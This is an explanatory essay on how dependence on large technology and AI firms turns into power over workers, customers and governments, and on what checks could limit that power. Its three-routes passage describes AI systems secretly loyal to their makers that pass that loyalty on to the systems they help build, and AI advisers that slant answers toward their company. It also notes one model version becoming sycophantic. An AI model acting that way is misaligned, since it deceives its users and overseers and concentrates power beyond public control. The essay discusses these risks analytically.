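# Power of large technology firms over an automated economy, and the checks needed to trust them

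## How dependence on a network gives its owner power

Large technology firms run many of the systems people use to find work, trade, communicate and keep records. These include search engines, app stores and social networks, as well as less visible systems such as the data centres whose computing power other businesses rent (cloud computing) and the artificial intelligence (AI) models that a growing number of products run on. The owner of such a system decides what users pay, what they may post or sell, who sees it, and on what grounds they can lose their account.

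Customers who dislike a network owner's terms can usually go elsewhere. The worry is about people who cannot. Automation could add to their number, because people whose work software can do may come to depend more on the firms that own the software, while those firms need them less as workers. Little besides their own restraint might then limit the owners' power. How far the public could trust them depends on checks, meaning arrangements that let someone outside a firm's leadership see, stop, punish or reverse what the firm does.

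In *Control and the Dark Side of Technological Progress*, Arnet (2026) put OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, at over 700 million weekly users. That count was already old when the essay appeared in February 2026, so it is best treated as a minimum.

### Why people find it hard to leave

A network effect exists when a service becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. The benefit can be direct, as with a telephone, which is more useful when more people have one. It can also come through a related market. Klemperer (2005), in *Network Effects and Switching Costs*, gives the example of computer hardware, where more users lead to more and better software. Because people want to join the network that others use, they choose partly by guessing what others will choose, and a network that people expect to win tends to win for that reason. Klemperer notes that if everyone believes a firm like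 Microsoft could win back any customers it lost, everyone may sensibly stay with it, even if it never offers the best product or a low price.

A switching cost is the money, time, data or contacts a customer spends or loses by moving to an alternative. Closing a bank account or learning new software takes effort, but switching can be much harder for a business. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, describes customers who have fitted their data, workflows, security processes and staff skills to one supplier's products and would face substantial switching costs. Sellers know this, and often charge low prices at first and high prices later, which Klemperer calls "bargain-then-ripoff" pricing.

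It is less clear how much harm follows. *Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2007) notes that firms compete hard for customers before locking them in, and that this can adequately replace ordinary competition. In the simplest models, the cheap opening offer exactly repays customers for the later overcharging. A firm that charges its existing customers high prices also leaves room for a cheaper newcomer to win new ones. Klemperer still thinks that switching costs often damage competition, though he grants that there is little convincing empirical evidence on profits and relies on theory and a few laboratory results. The repayment argument also covers only risks that buyers and sellers could foresee. Someone who joined a network ten years ago probably got no discount for the chance that automation would one day remove the alternatives.

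Those alternatives matter because they determine a person's outside option, the best thing available to someone who leaves. Leaving a network often makes you worse off than if it had never existed, because the other users are still there and you are now missing from it. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2024) measured this difference in experiments with more than 1,000 US college students, using real payments. If everyone else carried on as before, active users wanted an average of $55 to give up TikTok for four weeks and $47 to give up Instagram. Those amounts fell to $39 and $37 when the question assumed that the researchers had also asked all the other participating students at the university to deactivate for pay. When asked about deactivating all the participants' accounts together, including their own, the average user would have paid $24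 for TikTok and $6 for Instagram to make it happen.

So 60% of the TikTok users and 46% of the Instagram users among these students were using a service that they would have paid to switch off for everybody. A general dislike of technology does not explain this, since students in a parallel experiment on map apps wanted to keep the apps. The percentages may not hold for other people, because the sample contained only students and roughly half of those who began the surveys declined to take part in the deactivation study. But a network can make people more dependent on it by making life outside it worse, without improving what it offers them.

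### Emerson's rule

The sociologist Richard Emerson (1962) proposed in *Power-Dependence Relations* that A's power over B equals B's dependence on A. B's dependence rises with how much B has at stake in what A provides, and falls as it becomes easier and less expensive for B to get it elsewhere. Power here means the amount of resistance from B that A could overcome, so it isn't visible until A demands something B would rather refuse.

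Emerson argued that power belongs to a relationship, so it makes little sense to call someone powerful without saying over whom. He gave the example of two children who have only each other to play with, and so take turns. A third child then moves in nearby and befriends one of them. The child who now has a choice of playmates slowly begins to get his way with the one who doesn't, although neither of the original two has changed.

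An invented example with numbers shows how this applies to a technology firm. A driver earns 100 a day through an app. He could earn 90 elsewhere, and he would lose 5 by switching, so leaving is worth 85 to him. The firm behind the app can therefore worsen his terms by 15 a day, through lower pay or higher fees, before he leaves:

100 − (90 − 5) = 15

Now suppose that automation wipes out much of the other work he could do, and the best alternative pays 20. The same sum gives:

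100 − (20 − 5) = 85

The firm has not grown. It has the same drivers, customers and software as before, and a regulator who looked only at its size or its market share would notice nothing. (Emerson did not claim that dependence works by exact subtraction. He specified only the directions, and left the precise form as a question for observation.)

The firm also depends on the driver, and Emerson defined A's advantage as A's power over B minus B's power over A. If the firm would lose 3 a day without this driver, his power over it is 3, and after subtracting that, the firm's advantage in the example rises from 12 to 82. If the firm could replace him with a self-driving car, it would no longer lose the 3 either.

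Emerson listed four ways such an imbalance can shrink. B can come to want less of what A provides, find other sources, or make A value the relationship more, typically by giving A status. The weaker parties can also combine, as workers do in a union, so that A has nobody else to turn to. Emerson distinguished these from a fifth response, in which B gets used to A's demands and minds them less but remains just as exposed to the next one.

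Emerson also uses coalitions of weaker parties to explain how power becomes limited. A dean can make a professor hand in grades on time because the rest of the faculty back the demand. If the dean ordered the professor to polish the dean's car, the same colleagues would side with the professor.

### How much trust the driver needs

To rely on something is to plan on it, as one does with an alarm clock. Most philosophers think that trusting someone also means accepting being vulnerable to what that person decides to do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* entry, Annette Baier distinguishes the two by how people react when things go wrong. A person who merely relied feels disappointed, while a person who trusted can feel betrayed.

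Verification means finding out whether the other party did what it was supposed to do. Beyond some point, monitoring and constraining someone more means trusting them less. Verification alone also doesn't stop the other party from misbehaving. A driver who audits his payslips will discover a pay cut, but he then needs some way of reversing it or penalizing the firm.

Trusting a company, in this sense, means accepting exposure to a party whose conduct one cannot compel. In the example, the amount of trust is the difference between what the firm could take from a driver and what a check would prevent it from taking. A well-enforced law might, for instance, forbid the firm to worsen a driver's terms by more than 30 a day.

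| | Before automation | After automation |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings through the app | 100 | 100 |
| Best alternative, less the cost of switching | 85 | 15 |
| What the firm could take without a law | 15 | 85 |
| What the law prevents | 0 | 55 |
| What the driver must trust the firm not to take | 15 | 30 |

Even with the law in place, the driver has to trust the firm with twice as much after automation as before. Without the law, it would be more than five times as much.

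Russell Hardin argued that people are trustworthy when they have their own reasons to keep a relationship going, and so take the other side's interests into account. This fits companies fairly well, since a firm that needs drivers has a reason to treat them decently. But that reason is also the one most likely to weaken when drivers depend on one network, because a driver with nowhere else to go will stay even if treated badly. Hardin's critics say that he described only reliability, and that real trustworthiness requires goodwill or some moral commitment. Those seem hard to count on in a firm whose owners and managers change.

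### Power that nobody uses

The firm might have all this room to cut pay but keep it at 100, so the driver loses nothing. Does he still have a complaint?

In *Domination and Subordination*, the philosopher Philip Pettit (2026) defends a tradition in which one party dominates another when it has the power to interfere at will in the other's choices, whether or not it uses that power. Interference includes removing an option, replacing it with a worse one (by attaching a penalty, for instance), misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. His example is an employer who could fire a worker for speaking out about the government but lets the worker speak at election time. The worker speaks by permission, which the employer can withdraw. In an interview with the magazine Persuasion, Pettit also gave the example of the American colonies in the 1760s. The British Parliament lifted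 the Stamp Act, a tax that the colonists resented, but declared in an associated act that it had the right to introduce such taxes as it wished, and the colonists went on complaining.

If the driver earns 100 a day and keeps 85 of it only as long as the firm allows, he has good reason not to dispute an unfair rating or be seen at a protest against the company. Pettit's test for adequate protection is whether people can look each other in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. The driver fails it even when nobody has done anything to him. Fukuyama's *Economies of Scale, Part III* discusses the same kind of power in large platforms' ability to quietly amplify or suppress political speech. A Stanford working group he led in 2020 compared this ability to a loaded gun on a table, which everyone hopes the person opposite will not pick up.

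Critics object that domination, defined this way, is everywhere. A strong man could overpower his neighbours and a nurse could infect a wound instead of cleaning it, yet neither wrongs anyone merely by being able to. One reply, covered in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Domination* (2018), is to count only what someone can do without risking punishment from others. By that standard, a nurse who would go to prison for infecting a wound lacks the power to do it. This makes the idea more useful for judging firms, because it takes into account the penalties they would face. Pettit does not think the penalties must always be legal. Social norms and the fear of losing others' esteem may sometimes be enough, provided they clearly hold the powerful back.

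Other critics say that character and conduct matter too. They surely do, since a driver whose pay falls to 15 is worse off than one whose pay stays at 100. But Pettit and his fellow republican Frank Lovett deny that self-restraint by the powerful even reduces domination, because the powerful can drop it whenever they like. Their view probably leaves out some of what the driver has reason to care about, but it is more convincing as a reason to want checks early. By the time a firm has shown that it will abuse its position, the people who depend on it may have few ways left to object.

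Philosophers also disagree about whether a company is the right target for the complaint. Niko Kolodny, the critic whom Pettit answers, thinks the deeper wrong is inferiority to another *person*, and that ranking someone below a collective body is a kind of category mistake. On his view, the driver's complaint would have to be against whoever controls the firm. Pettit allows that collective agents can dominate. The two views differ much less for a company that one founder controls than for one with thousands of shareholders.

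### Where the power sits

AI reaches its users through a chain of suppliers, and a firm can hold power at any layer of it. The general principle, which Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, takes from the economics of supply chains, is that control of an input nobody else can supply amounts to control of whatever requires it. In outline, control of each layer allows the following:

- Chips: deciding who gets scarce processors, and setting the technical standards that software must follow to run on them.
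- Cloud computing: setting the price of computing power, rationing it, or refusing service to a customer.
- Models: defining permitted uses, changing the interface on which other products depend, and deciding how long to keep users' data.
- Applications: watching how people work or communicate, and setting the measures by which employers judge performance.
- App stores and networks that reach users: charging for access, excluding products, and ranking what people see.

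A supplier's refusal to sell can be a bigger threat than a price rise. Akimitsu finds that ownership is most concentrated far from the user, and points out that a price rise for an input such as a refined mineral barely matters because the input makes up so little of the final cost, whereas losing it stops production. Dependence in one layer can also limit choice in another. Marciniak observes that a customer may have several AI models to choose from and still depend on one cloud provider that hosts them all.

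Marciniak, who does not consider size wrong in itself, sees the greatest danger where four conditions coincide: people need the service to take part in economic or social life, the provider is hard to replace, its decisions are opaque, and nobody can get those decisions effectively reviewed. Emerson's rule covers the first two conditions. The other two concern checks, on which opinions fall into roughly four camps.

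Some people expect automation to take away the public's leverage, meaning its ability to impose consequences on a powerful party that ignores it, so that existing checks weaken just as people come to need them. Others think competition is the safest check, because it gives people somewhere else to go without handing control to a government that might abuse it. A more optimistic group thinks companies can bind themselves by making promises that would be hard or impossible to break later. A fourth group doubts that competition or promises will be enough, and wants public rules or public ownership of the systems people cannot do without.

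## The view that automation will leave the public without leverage

In the earlier example, automation first took away most of the driver's other options and then let the firm replace him. The people who worry most about automation think that both could happen to almost everyone, and that governments as well as employers would stop needing the public. They think this could happen without anyone planning it.

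### From a hiring freeze to an empty office

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) begin with a large white-collar company in 2030. Its chief executive can buy an AI system that works 20% faster and 10% better than any junior employee for $10,000 a year, a saving they put at 80% or more. Few firms would sack everyone at once, since the system still makes mistakes and mass layoffs look bad. So the company hires fewer graduates, then stops hiring them after the next model comes out. A recession or a bad quarter then gives it a reason to lay off the remaining juniors. Better systems take over most of management's work, until only the top executives are left. In a few firms, the board eventually replaces them too. At each step, a company that holds back risks losing to competitors that automate.

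Drago and Laine call the last stage their most speculative, and they expect regulation, unions, high costs and sceptical managers to slow the earlier ones. They also leave out small businesses and physical work, because robots lag behind software. The order of events still matters for leverage, because a hiring freeze mostly hurts people who don't work at the firm yet and so can't strike against it. The senior staff, who have the most bargaining power, feel the change last.

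### Why the powerful might stop investing in people

According to *The Intelligence Curse*, states and companies look after people because people bring in money, as taxpayers or employees, and because they can threaten a leader's hold on power by voting or revolting. A state that depends on its citizens' taxes gains from building schools and keeping courts honest. A technology company that needs programmers will offer perks such as laundry service to keep them.

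Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, would remove the first reason. Drago and Laine compare the result to rentier states, countries that get most of their income from a resource such as oil and often neglect their citizens, though Norway has not. They expect this "intelligence curse" to be stronger than the oil version because oil runs out while AI would keep improving, and because an oil state still needs people to staff its army and civil service, jobs that AI could also do.

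They also suggest looking at where governments get their revenue to tell whether this is happening. In 2022, taxes on companies made up 11.5% of government revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Norway gets about 30% of its revenue from oil, and Saudi Arabia 75%. If rich countries start to depend on AI companies for revenue the way these two depend on oil, the curse is taking hold. The AI companies would be the new rentiers, selling every other business the labour it used to hire and competing with some of those businesses.

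Those with an incentive to neglect people may not act on it. Drago and Laine reply that societies gradually adopt whatever wins wars and succeeds in markets. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite could fight with bronze weapons, and that elite dominated. Iron let societies draw armies from much of the population, and power and wealth then spread more widely. The example makes the direction of the pressure believable, but it is weak evidence of how quickly an established democracy would give way.

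### When workers lose their share

Whether people stop bringing in money depends on how easily machines can stand in for them. A common formula in economics gives output Y from capital K (machines, buildings, software) and labour L:

Y = [aK^r + (1 − a)L^r]^(1/r)

Here a is the weight on capital, and r describes how the two combine. When r is above zero, machines substitute easily for people. When r is below zero, machines and people complement each other, as hammers and hands do. (Economists usually quote the elasticity of substitution, which is 1/(1 − r) and equals one when r is zero.) If competition makes firms pay for each input according to what a little more of it would add, the share of income that goes to workers is:

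(1 − a)L^r / [aK^r + (1 − a)L^r]

Suppose a = 0.4 and there is one unit each of capital and labour, so workers get 60%. Then suppose the number of machines grows a hundredfold while the workforce stays the same.

| | Substitutes (r = 0.5), K = 1 | Substitutes, K = 100 | Complements (r = −1), K = 1 | Complements, K = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 1.00 | 21.16 | 1.00 | 1.66 |
| Total wages | 0.60 | 2.76 | 0.60 | 1.64 |
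| Labour share | 60% | 13% | 60% | 99% |
| Owners' income lost if everyone stops working | 60% | 13% | 100% | 100% |

A hundredfold increase in machines makes labor scarce if the machines need workers, and workers then collect nearly all the income. If the machines can replace workers, workers get a small share of a much larger output. Their wages still rise more than fourfold and end up higher than in the first case, but a strike by the entire workforce would reduce the owners' income by only 13%, assuming that the machines keep running.

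So rising wages don't show that workers are keeping their leverage. In the fuller model in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), more AI can raise the wage while lowering the labour share, but it lowers the share only if the elasticity of substitution is above one. The US labour share fell from 67.8% in 1987 to 58.4% in 2019, according to government data in *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026). The paper still estimates that further automation would raise average wages.

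Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, expect the world to move from the right side of the table to the left. The economist Thomas Piketty argued that wealth tends to concentrate because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel believe he was wrong about the past, because accumulating capital made labour scarce and raised wages. They cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital has not substituted easily for labour, at least in the US. They argue that robots able to build and run more robots would end this effect on wages, and nearly all income would then go to the owners of capital.

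Few Americans own much capital. The Gini index measures inequality from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. In the US, it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and more than 0.9 for public stocks. In 2022, 42% of Americans owned no stocks at all. Moll, Rachel and Restrepo (2019) argued that studies of automation should track its effects on wealth as well as wages.

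The economist Brian Albrecht thinks Trammell and Patel skip a stage. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), he points out that a labour share that falls from 60% to 30% is very different from one that falls to zero. It can reach zero only if machines are perfect substitutes for people in everything or capital piles up without limit. Capital can pile up without limit only if the return on new machines stays high forever. If AI hardware loses 30% of its value each year because next year's is better, and savers want 3% for waiting, the return has to stay above 33% no matter how many machines there are.

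*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) gives another reason why the fall might stop. If production needs some physical task that machines can never do, labour keeps a positive share of income. In the paper's simplest model, the size of that share depends on how important such work is to production.

Albrecht is probably right that a share of exactly zero is an extreme case, but people could lose most of their leverage long before that, as the 13% in the table suggests. The physical bottleneck is a more serious problem for the argument, because workers whose work is essential to production may be able to stop it even if they earn a modest share of income.

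### From income to power

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) examine how the loss of human work could affect the economy, the state and culture. They argue that these systems serve people partly because people deliberately steer them, for instance by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because the systems can't run without people. The second reason is easy to overlook because nobody has lived in a society that could run without people.

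AI that can do strikers' work makes it cheaper for an employer to wait out a strike. A boycott works only if customers have money to withhold and the company depends on it. Once most income goes to the owners of capital, companies could depend less on consumers and do more of their business with one another, in energy, computing power and robots. That is some way off, since consumer spending accounts for around 70% of US output. Losing ordinary people's spending would also hurt a firm that relies on advertising to them sooner than one that sells to other firms.

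Governments need people to pay taxes and enforce orders. A ruler can't badly mistreat the population that supplies the police and army, because those forces might overthrow the government or stand aside while someone else does. Individual soldiers can also refuse to fire. Autonomous weapons would weaken both restraints, and mass surveillance could let a state break up a protest before it grew. Judges and officials use discretion too, and AI may take over some of their work.

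The argument also extends to culture. Beliefs and customs have so far needed people to keep them alive and pass them on, so the ones that ruined their followers tended to die out. If AI systems write and pass on much of what people read, ideas could spread even if they harm the people who hold them. This matters for leverage because strikes, boycotts and protests depend on many people believing that others will join in.

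Kulveit and colleagues argue that companies can influence both the state, which is usually expected to regulate them, and public opinion, which is usually expected to restrain the state. The tobacco industry spent decades using its money to shape both laws and attitudes. A company that automation has made richer can do the same, while the people who would object have less to bargain with.

Unlike Drago and Laine, Kulveit and colleagues worry that power may end up with AI systems, with nobody really in charge, though the early steps are much the same in either case. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios like theirs for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose their influence. The criticism is fair, because in the early stages people would still have jobs, votes and money, and might use them to slow automation. Kulveit and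 colleagues answer that firms and states that resist will fall behind those that don't, but it is uncertain how strong that pressure would be. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sensibly requires anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment to explain why the means of correction would fail, since concentrated power doesn't by itself amount to permanent disempowerment.

### Three routes to concentrated power

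Large undertakings have always needed many willing people. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed 130,000 at its peak, and Amazon takes 1.5 million to run. Their leaders had to convince those people that the work was at least acceptable. A workforce of AI systems might need no convincing, which is the starting point for 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*. The organisation, which gives career advice, describes three routes by which a few people could end up making all the important decisions:

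- Seizing institutions. Military AI systems might obey one official instead of the law, or be secretly loyal to the company that built them. Secretly loyal systems could pass the loyalty on to the systems they help to build.
- Economic forces. AI companies might provide most of a government's revenue, or one company or country might grow richer than the rest of the world combined.
- Interference with public understanding. Secrecy, the speed of change or AI advisers that favour their makers could keep people from seeing what is happening and organising against it.

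80,000 Hours expects these to reinforce one another but calls much of this speculative. Coups almost never happen in mature democracies, and no company today earns as much as 1% of world output. 80,000 Hours also thinks people who are powerful now will fight hard to keep their power, which could help keep power spread out.

Interference with public understanding is the least studied of the three, but it may be the one that technology firms are best placed to attempt. A company whose power is in dispute could also own the network where people argue about it and the AI model they ask for advice. It could distort public understanding without lying or hiding posts, just by failing to notice that its model's answers lean in its favour.

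### Firms or the state

Although governments make the laws, automation could make them dependent on a few firms. A government that taxes millions of workers doesn't depend much on any one of them. If most of its revenue came from five AI companies, each could do it serious damage by investing elsewhere. By Emerson's rule, the companies would have power over the government to the extent that it couldn't replace them. The government might also rent its administration, its intelligence analysis and part of its defence from the same firms.

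Moving capital abroad could also become easier. Trammell and Patel imagine an investor with equal capital in two countries, one of which raises its taxes. The investor puts all new investment into the other. The low-tax country then has twice as much capital as the other after around a decade if capital earns 5% a year, but after one year if it earns 100%. Robot factories also wouldn't need to stay near skilled workers.

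The state has advantages that no company can match. It can send the police into a data centre, and a company's shares are worth something only because courts enforce the owners' rights. The technology analyst Ben Thompson finds it contradictory to imagine that AI will dominate everything while property law stays the same, according to Slashdot's *Stratechery Pushes Back on AI Capital Dystopia Predictions*. For firms to have more power than the state, it would have to be strong enough to protect their property but too dependent on them to tax or regulate that property. Small countries that court large investors are sometimes in a somewhat similar position. This is harder to imagine in a country that is home to the main data centres and their owners, at least while its government can still run its army without the firms' help.

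Even if the state won, citizens might not get their leverage back and might instead depend on a government that no longer needed them.

### What a basic income would leave out

The usual remedy for lost wages is a basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work. Suppose the driver gets 80 a day on top of his 100 from the app. He is much better off, but he gets the 80 whether he stays or leaves, so the firm can still take 85 from him before he quits. However, losing his job would no longer ruin him, so he and other drivers could hold out for longer if they went on strike.

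That helps only while the firm needs drivers. Once it has self-driving cars, he depends on whoever pays him the 80. If the payment drops to 40, he has no work or taxes to withhold in protest. The payment has restored his purchasing power, but he holds it by permission, as the worker in Pettit's example held his freedom to speak.

Kulveit and colleagues describe redistribution as shifting the burden onto the state. In their view, it repairs the economic problem by making people rely even more on a government that has less reason to listen to them and now has economic leverage over them. Drago and Laine doubt that governments would pay, since the money would bring them no return and a country that taxed its AI companies to fund redistribution could fall behind its rivals. Trammell and Patel think redistribution should get politically easier as long as democracy lasts, because high incomes would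 no longer be needed to encourage hard work and voters see inherited capital as less deserved than wages. They still expect mobile capital to be hard to tax.

How much leverage people keep depends on who can cut the payment. A company's board can stop a voluntary payment, but people can vote out legislators who cut a public one. Voting shares in the companies, held directly or through a public fund, could give people some say over the source of the money. *Position* (2026) proposes a tax on tokens, the small units of text that AI models process, and argues that governments should pass it before they lose their reason to care about citizens' needs. People can also win a right to an income more easily while they can still go on strike.

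### Whether there would still be work

Economists often object that people would keep some work even if machines became better at everything, because of comparative advantage. Suppose computing power is scarce, and an AI system is a thousand times better than a person at designing drugs but only twice as good at keeping accounts. Its owner would gain most by using it to design drugs and hiring people to keep the accounts.

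This is true as long as machine capacity stays scarce, but it doesn't mean the accountants will be paid well. If renting a machine to do a day's bookkeeping costs $5, nobody has much reason to pay a person more than that. *The Intelligence Curse* cites the researcher Matthew Barnett's argument that people, unlike AI systems, have a biological minimum wage because they need to eat, so competition could push pay below what a person can live on. The $5 price also limits a bookkeeper's leverage, because an employer could replace a day of her work for roughly that amount.

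Thompson raises a related objection, reported by Slashdot, that new kinds of work will appear, as they did when farming stopped employing most people. Kulveit and colleagues respond that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and people could move into more complex ones, whereas AI could learn the new tasks too. Modelling by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, which Drago and Laine cite, supports both sides to some extent. In their model, wages collapse if AI comes to do every task, but if some tasks remain out of its reach, wages fall sharply and later recover.

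Some jobs may also survive because customers want a person to do them. Drago and Laine argue that even if parents want human teachers, nobody will have a reason to fund the schools. That seems too strong, because people who own capital would still have children and would pay for human teachers, nurses and musicians. But a tutor who can stop working for one wealthy family has little leverage over the company that supplies everyone's software.

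### The vote

The right to vote doesn't depend on having a job, and students and pensioners already have it. In response to the fear of gradual disempowerment, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Count AIs* that people will keep the power to elect representatives and regulate AI. People could, for example, forbid AI in critical sectors, or tax its earnings and share out the proceeds.

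This objection is difficult for people who expect the public to lose its leverage, because elections are a working check that automation doesn't obviously weaken. 80,000 Hours suggests that elections might be too infrequent to keep up with very fast change, and that lobbying and misinformation could distort them. Kulveit and colleagues expect politicians to rely on AI for advice, for drafting laws and even for knowing what the law is, until the people voters elect decide very little. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) goes further and calls it delusional to expect democratic institutions to check this kind of power. It quotes the economic historian Karl Polanyi's remark that American voters, even with universal suffrage, were powerless against owners. But the United States later adopted antitrust laws and a federal income tax, so voters can't have been entirely powerless.

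The better reply is that a government that ignored or cancelled an election today would risk strikes, unpaid taxes and soldiers who wouldn't obey. People usually don't have to carry out these threats, but the threats help explain why losing politicians leave office. Automation could remove them even if every election law stayed in place. Whether governments would still respect the vote without them is partly a historical question, and the evidence includes the record of oil states and how working people won the vote.

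Trammell and Patel think democracy could survive automation. In their view, people can have real power because they are able to cause destruction as well as because they are needed for production, and many may keep their destructive power after they are no longer needed for production. But they don't want anyone to be able to cripple the world. They hope for a system deliberately designed to leave ordinary people with enough power to demand a say, much as people took up going to the gym once work stopped keeping them fit. They mostly leave open what that system would look like.

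AI might also help voters organise better. *Agentic Inequality* (2025) suggests that AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, could draft policy proposals and run campaigns for groups that can't afford professional staff. That would give voters more influence if the groups could use agents as good as those companies use, though many groups would probably be renting their agents from the companies they were campaigning against.

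## The view that competition is a safer check than government control

Some people think competition between AI companies protects the public better than a government could, since a company that treats its customers badly will lose them to a rival. For example, a group campaigning against one AI company could rent AI agents from another. People who hold this view often also argue that a government powerful enough to control AI companies would be more dangerous than the companies are. You can accept either argument without the other, as some of the scholars below do.

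### The natural-monopoly argument

A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than several. If C(Q) is the cost of supplying a quantity Q, which two firms would split into Q1 and Q2, the condition is:

C(Q1 + Q2) < C(Q1) + C(Q2)

This tends to hold when something costs a lot to set up and little to supply, such as a railway line. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, argued that the most capable foundation models, large AI models that people can adapt to many uses, were heading the same way. Training such a model was expensive, but answering each additional question cost very little, so the average cost fell as more people used it. Data, computing power and skilled researchers were also scarce, which made it hard for newcomers to catch up. Since these models could be useful in almost any industry, a winning firm might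 eventually have a part in nearly all production and trade.

Vipra and Korinek wanted antitrust authorities to keep the leading developers from taking over the markets for products built on their models. They also thought the developers might need to be regulated like public utilities, with rules on prices, quality and equal access. But they expected strong competition among models slightly behind the best. Their disagreement with later critics is therefore largely about how much customers lose by using a slightly weaker model.

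### Goldstein and Salib's answer

Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, agree that training is expensive and answering questions is cheap, but argue that the cost of training should be compared with the size of the market. They put the cost of training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at about $100 million, and cite speculation that GPT-5 cost closer to $1 billion. Running ChatGPT for all its users might cost around $5 billion, while OpenAI expected to take in more than $13 billion in 2025.

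On those numbers, one firm would spend $6 billion to serve the market, and two firms sharing it would spend $7 billion. One firm is cheaper, so the market is still a natural monopoly under the definition above. But the second training run costs less than a tenth of the revenue, so both firms could survive, which is probably what customers care about.

But the comparison leaves out most research spending, and a rival that wants to build the best model has to pay for research too. Two firms selling identical products could also cut prices until neither recovered its training costs, though differences between products make this less likely. Goldstein and Salib point out that some users find Anthropic's model, Claude, less frustrating than ChatGPT, and some may happily pay for both.

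Their stronger argument is that a company doesn't need to build the best model to compete. They cite an estimate that the cost of training a model of a given quality halves every eight months. A model that costs $1 billion to train today would then cost $125 million in two years. Capability also rises slowly with the computing power used in training, following a power law. Suppose, to pick a convenient number, that performance is proportional to computing power raised to the power 0.1. Doubling performance would then take 2^10, or 1,024, times as much computing power, and a company with a tenth of the leader's computing power would reach 79% of its performance:

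0.1^0.1 ≈ 0.79

Goldstein and Salib's main example is the Chinese company DeepSeek, which reported in late 2024 that it had trained its V3 model for just over $5 million. They say the model far outperformed GPT-4 and was only slightly behind OpenAI's best model at the time. Barnett (2026), in *A "Minority Report" on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem*, also opposes early antitrust action, but he cites industry estimates that put DeepSeek's total development and infrastructure costs at around $500 million. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that the smaller figure leaves out research, but they point out that OpenAI had research costs too, and that others can now repeat DeepSeek's work for about $5 million because the research is done. That helps a company that wants to copy one model, but one that hopes to keep up year after year would presumably also have to pay much of the remaining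 development and infrastructure costs.

Being slightly behind can also matter a great deal. A follower's model may be good enough to help someone write a letter, but not to defend a computer network against the owner of the best model. 80,000 Hours describes how the gap might even widen if the first company to automate AI research uses its models to improve the next ones faster than its competitors can follow. It also thinks this feedback might be weak, in which case competitors would catch up, as Goldstein and Salib expect.

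### User data and training environments

A small early lead could also grow through a network effect. The law professor Tejas Narechania argued that a company with more users collects more data, which it can use to improve its model and attract still more users.

Goldstein and Salib reply that user data no longer contributes much to progress. Until late 2024, developers improved their models mostly by training them on more human writing. They now rely more on reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a hard problem and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. This requires engineers who can build good virtual environments, with problems to solve and reliable ways to check the answers. A developer doesn't get these from having many users. Training on users' preferences can even make a model worse, as OpenAI found in 2025 when a version of GPT-4o became sycophantic.

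User data could become important again. Goldstein and Salib imagine a model learning an electrician's job by watching through a camera and telling a person what to do. They think well-designed rewards might still be the scarce input, and that the developer might have to pay the person, who would then be more of a teacher than a user.

This answers Narechania well, but it doesn't remove switching costs. A person whose assistant has years of their correspondence may stay with it even if the developer learns nothing from their data.

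### Why some market power might help

Goldstein and Salib also doubt that regulators should act even if AI became a natural monopoly. They draw on work by Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who won the 2025 Nobel prize in economics. Aghion and Howitt argue that innovation is greatest when firms face enough competition to make them improve but can still profit from what they invent. Patents work on a similar principle by giving inventors a temporary monopoly.

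The AI market might already be close to this balance. The few companies with the best models can charge more until cheaper models catch up, and then they have to invent something else. OpenAI charged $10 per million input tokens for its o3 model, but only $1.25 for the more capable GPT-5 in August 2025. Under utility regulation, officials would instead set prices and quality standards. Goldstein and Salib think this would be disastrous because even experts disagree about how AI will develop, so it is better to let many companies make bets, most of which will fail.

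The International Center for Law & Economics similarly argues in *The Great AI Monopoly That Wasn't* that lasting market power and demonstrable harm to competition "remain elusive" several years into the boom. This is a reasonable objection to claims that a monopoly already exists, but it is weaker evidence about the future, since companies still trying to win customers have good reason to keep prices low.

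### Leaders that lost their place

Barnett thinks regulators underestimate how often technology companies lose their lead. In the 2000s, many people considered Nokia and BlackBerry unbeatable in mobile phones, but the iPhone and phones running Google's Android soon made both insignificant. Facebook was once the clear leader in social networking, yet the share of US teenagers using it fell from 71% in 2014–15 to 32% in 2022.

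The surveys Barnett cites also show that Instagram's share rose from 52% to 62% over the same period. Facebook's parent company also owns Instagram, so many of the teenagers who left Facebook remained with the same firm. Phone buyers who left Nokia moved to Apple and Google, which now use their app stores to control which programs reach them. A leading company can therefore lose its position without its users becoming much less dependent on whichever company leads the market. The risk of losing its position gives a company some reason to treat people well, but only if it thinks that treating them badly would make this happen sooner.

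### Open-weight models as an exit

An open-weight model could protect people even if the leading companies stopped competing. Anyone can download the trained parameters and run the model on their own computers or rented ones. The developer can't later raise the price, read the user's data or close the account. If the developer changes the terms for future models, people still have the copies they downloaded.

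Emerson's rule shows why this would matter even to businesses that never use an open-weight model. Suppose a business gets 100 of value a day from a company's model, an open-weight model would give it 80 after the cost of running it, and switching would cost 5. The company can worsen its terms by at most 25 before the business leaves:

100 − (80 − 5) = 25

If the best open-weight model gave it only 50, the company could take 55. The option to switch to an open-weight model never disappears, but it becomes less useful if developers stop publishing good new ones. The argument therefore depends partly on how far open-weight models lag behind the best models.

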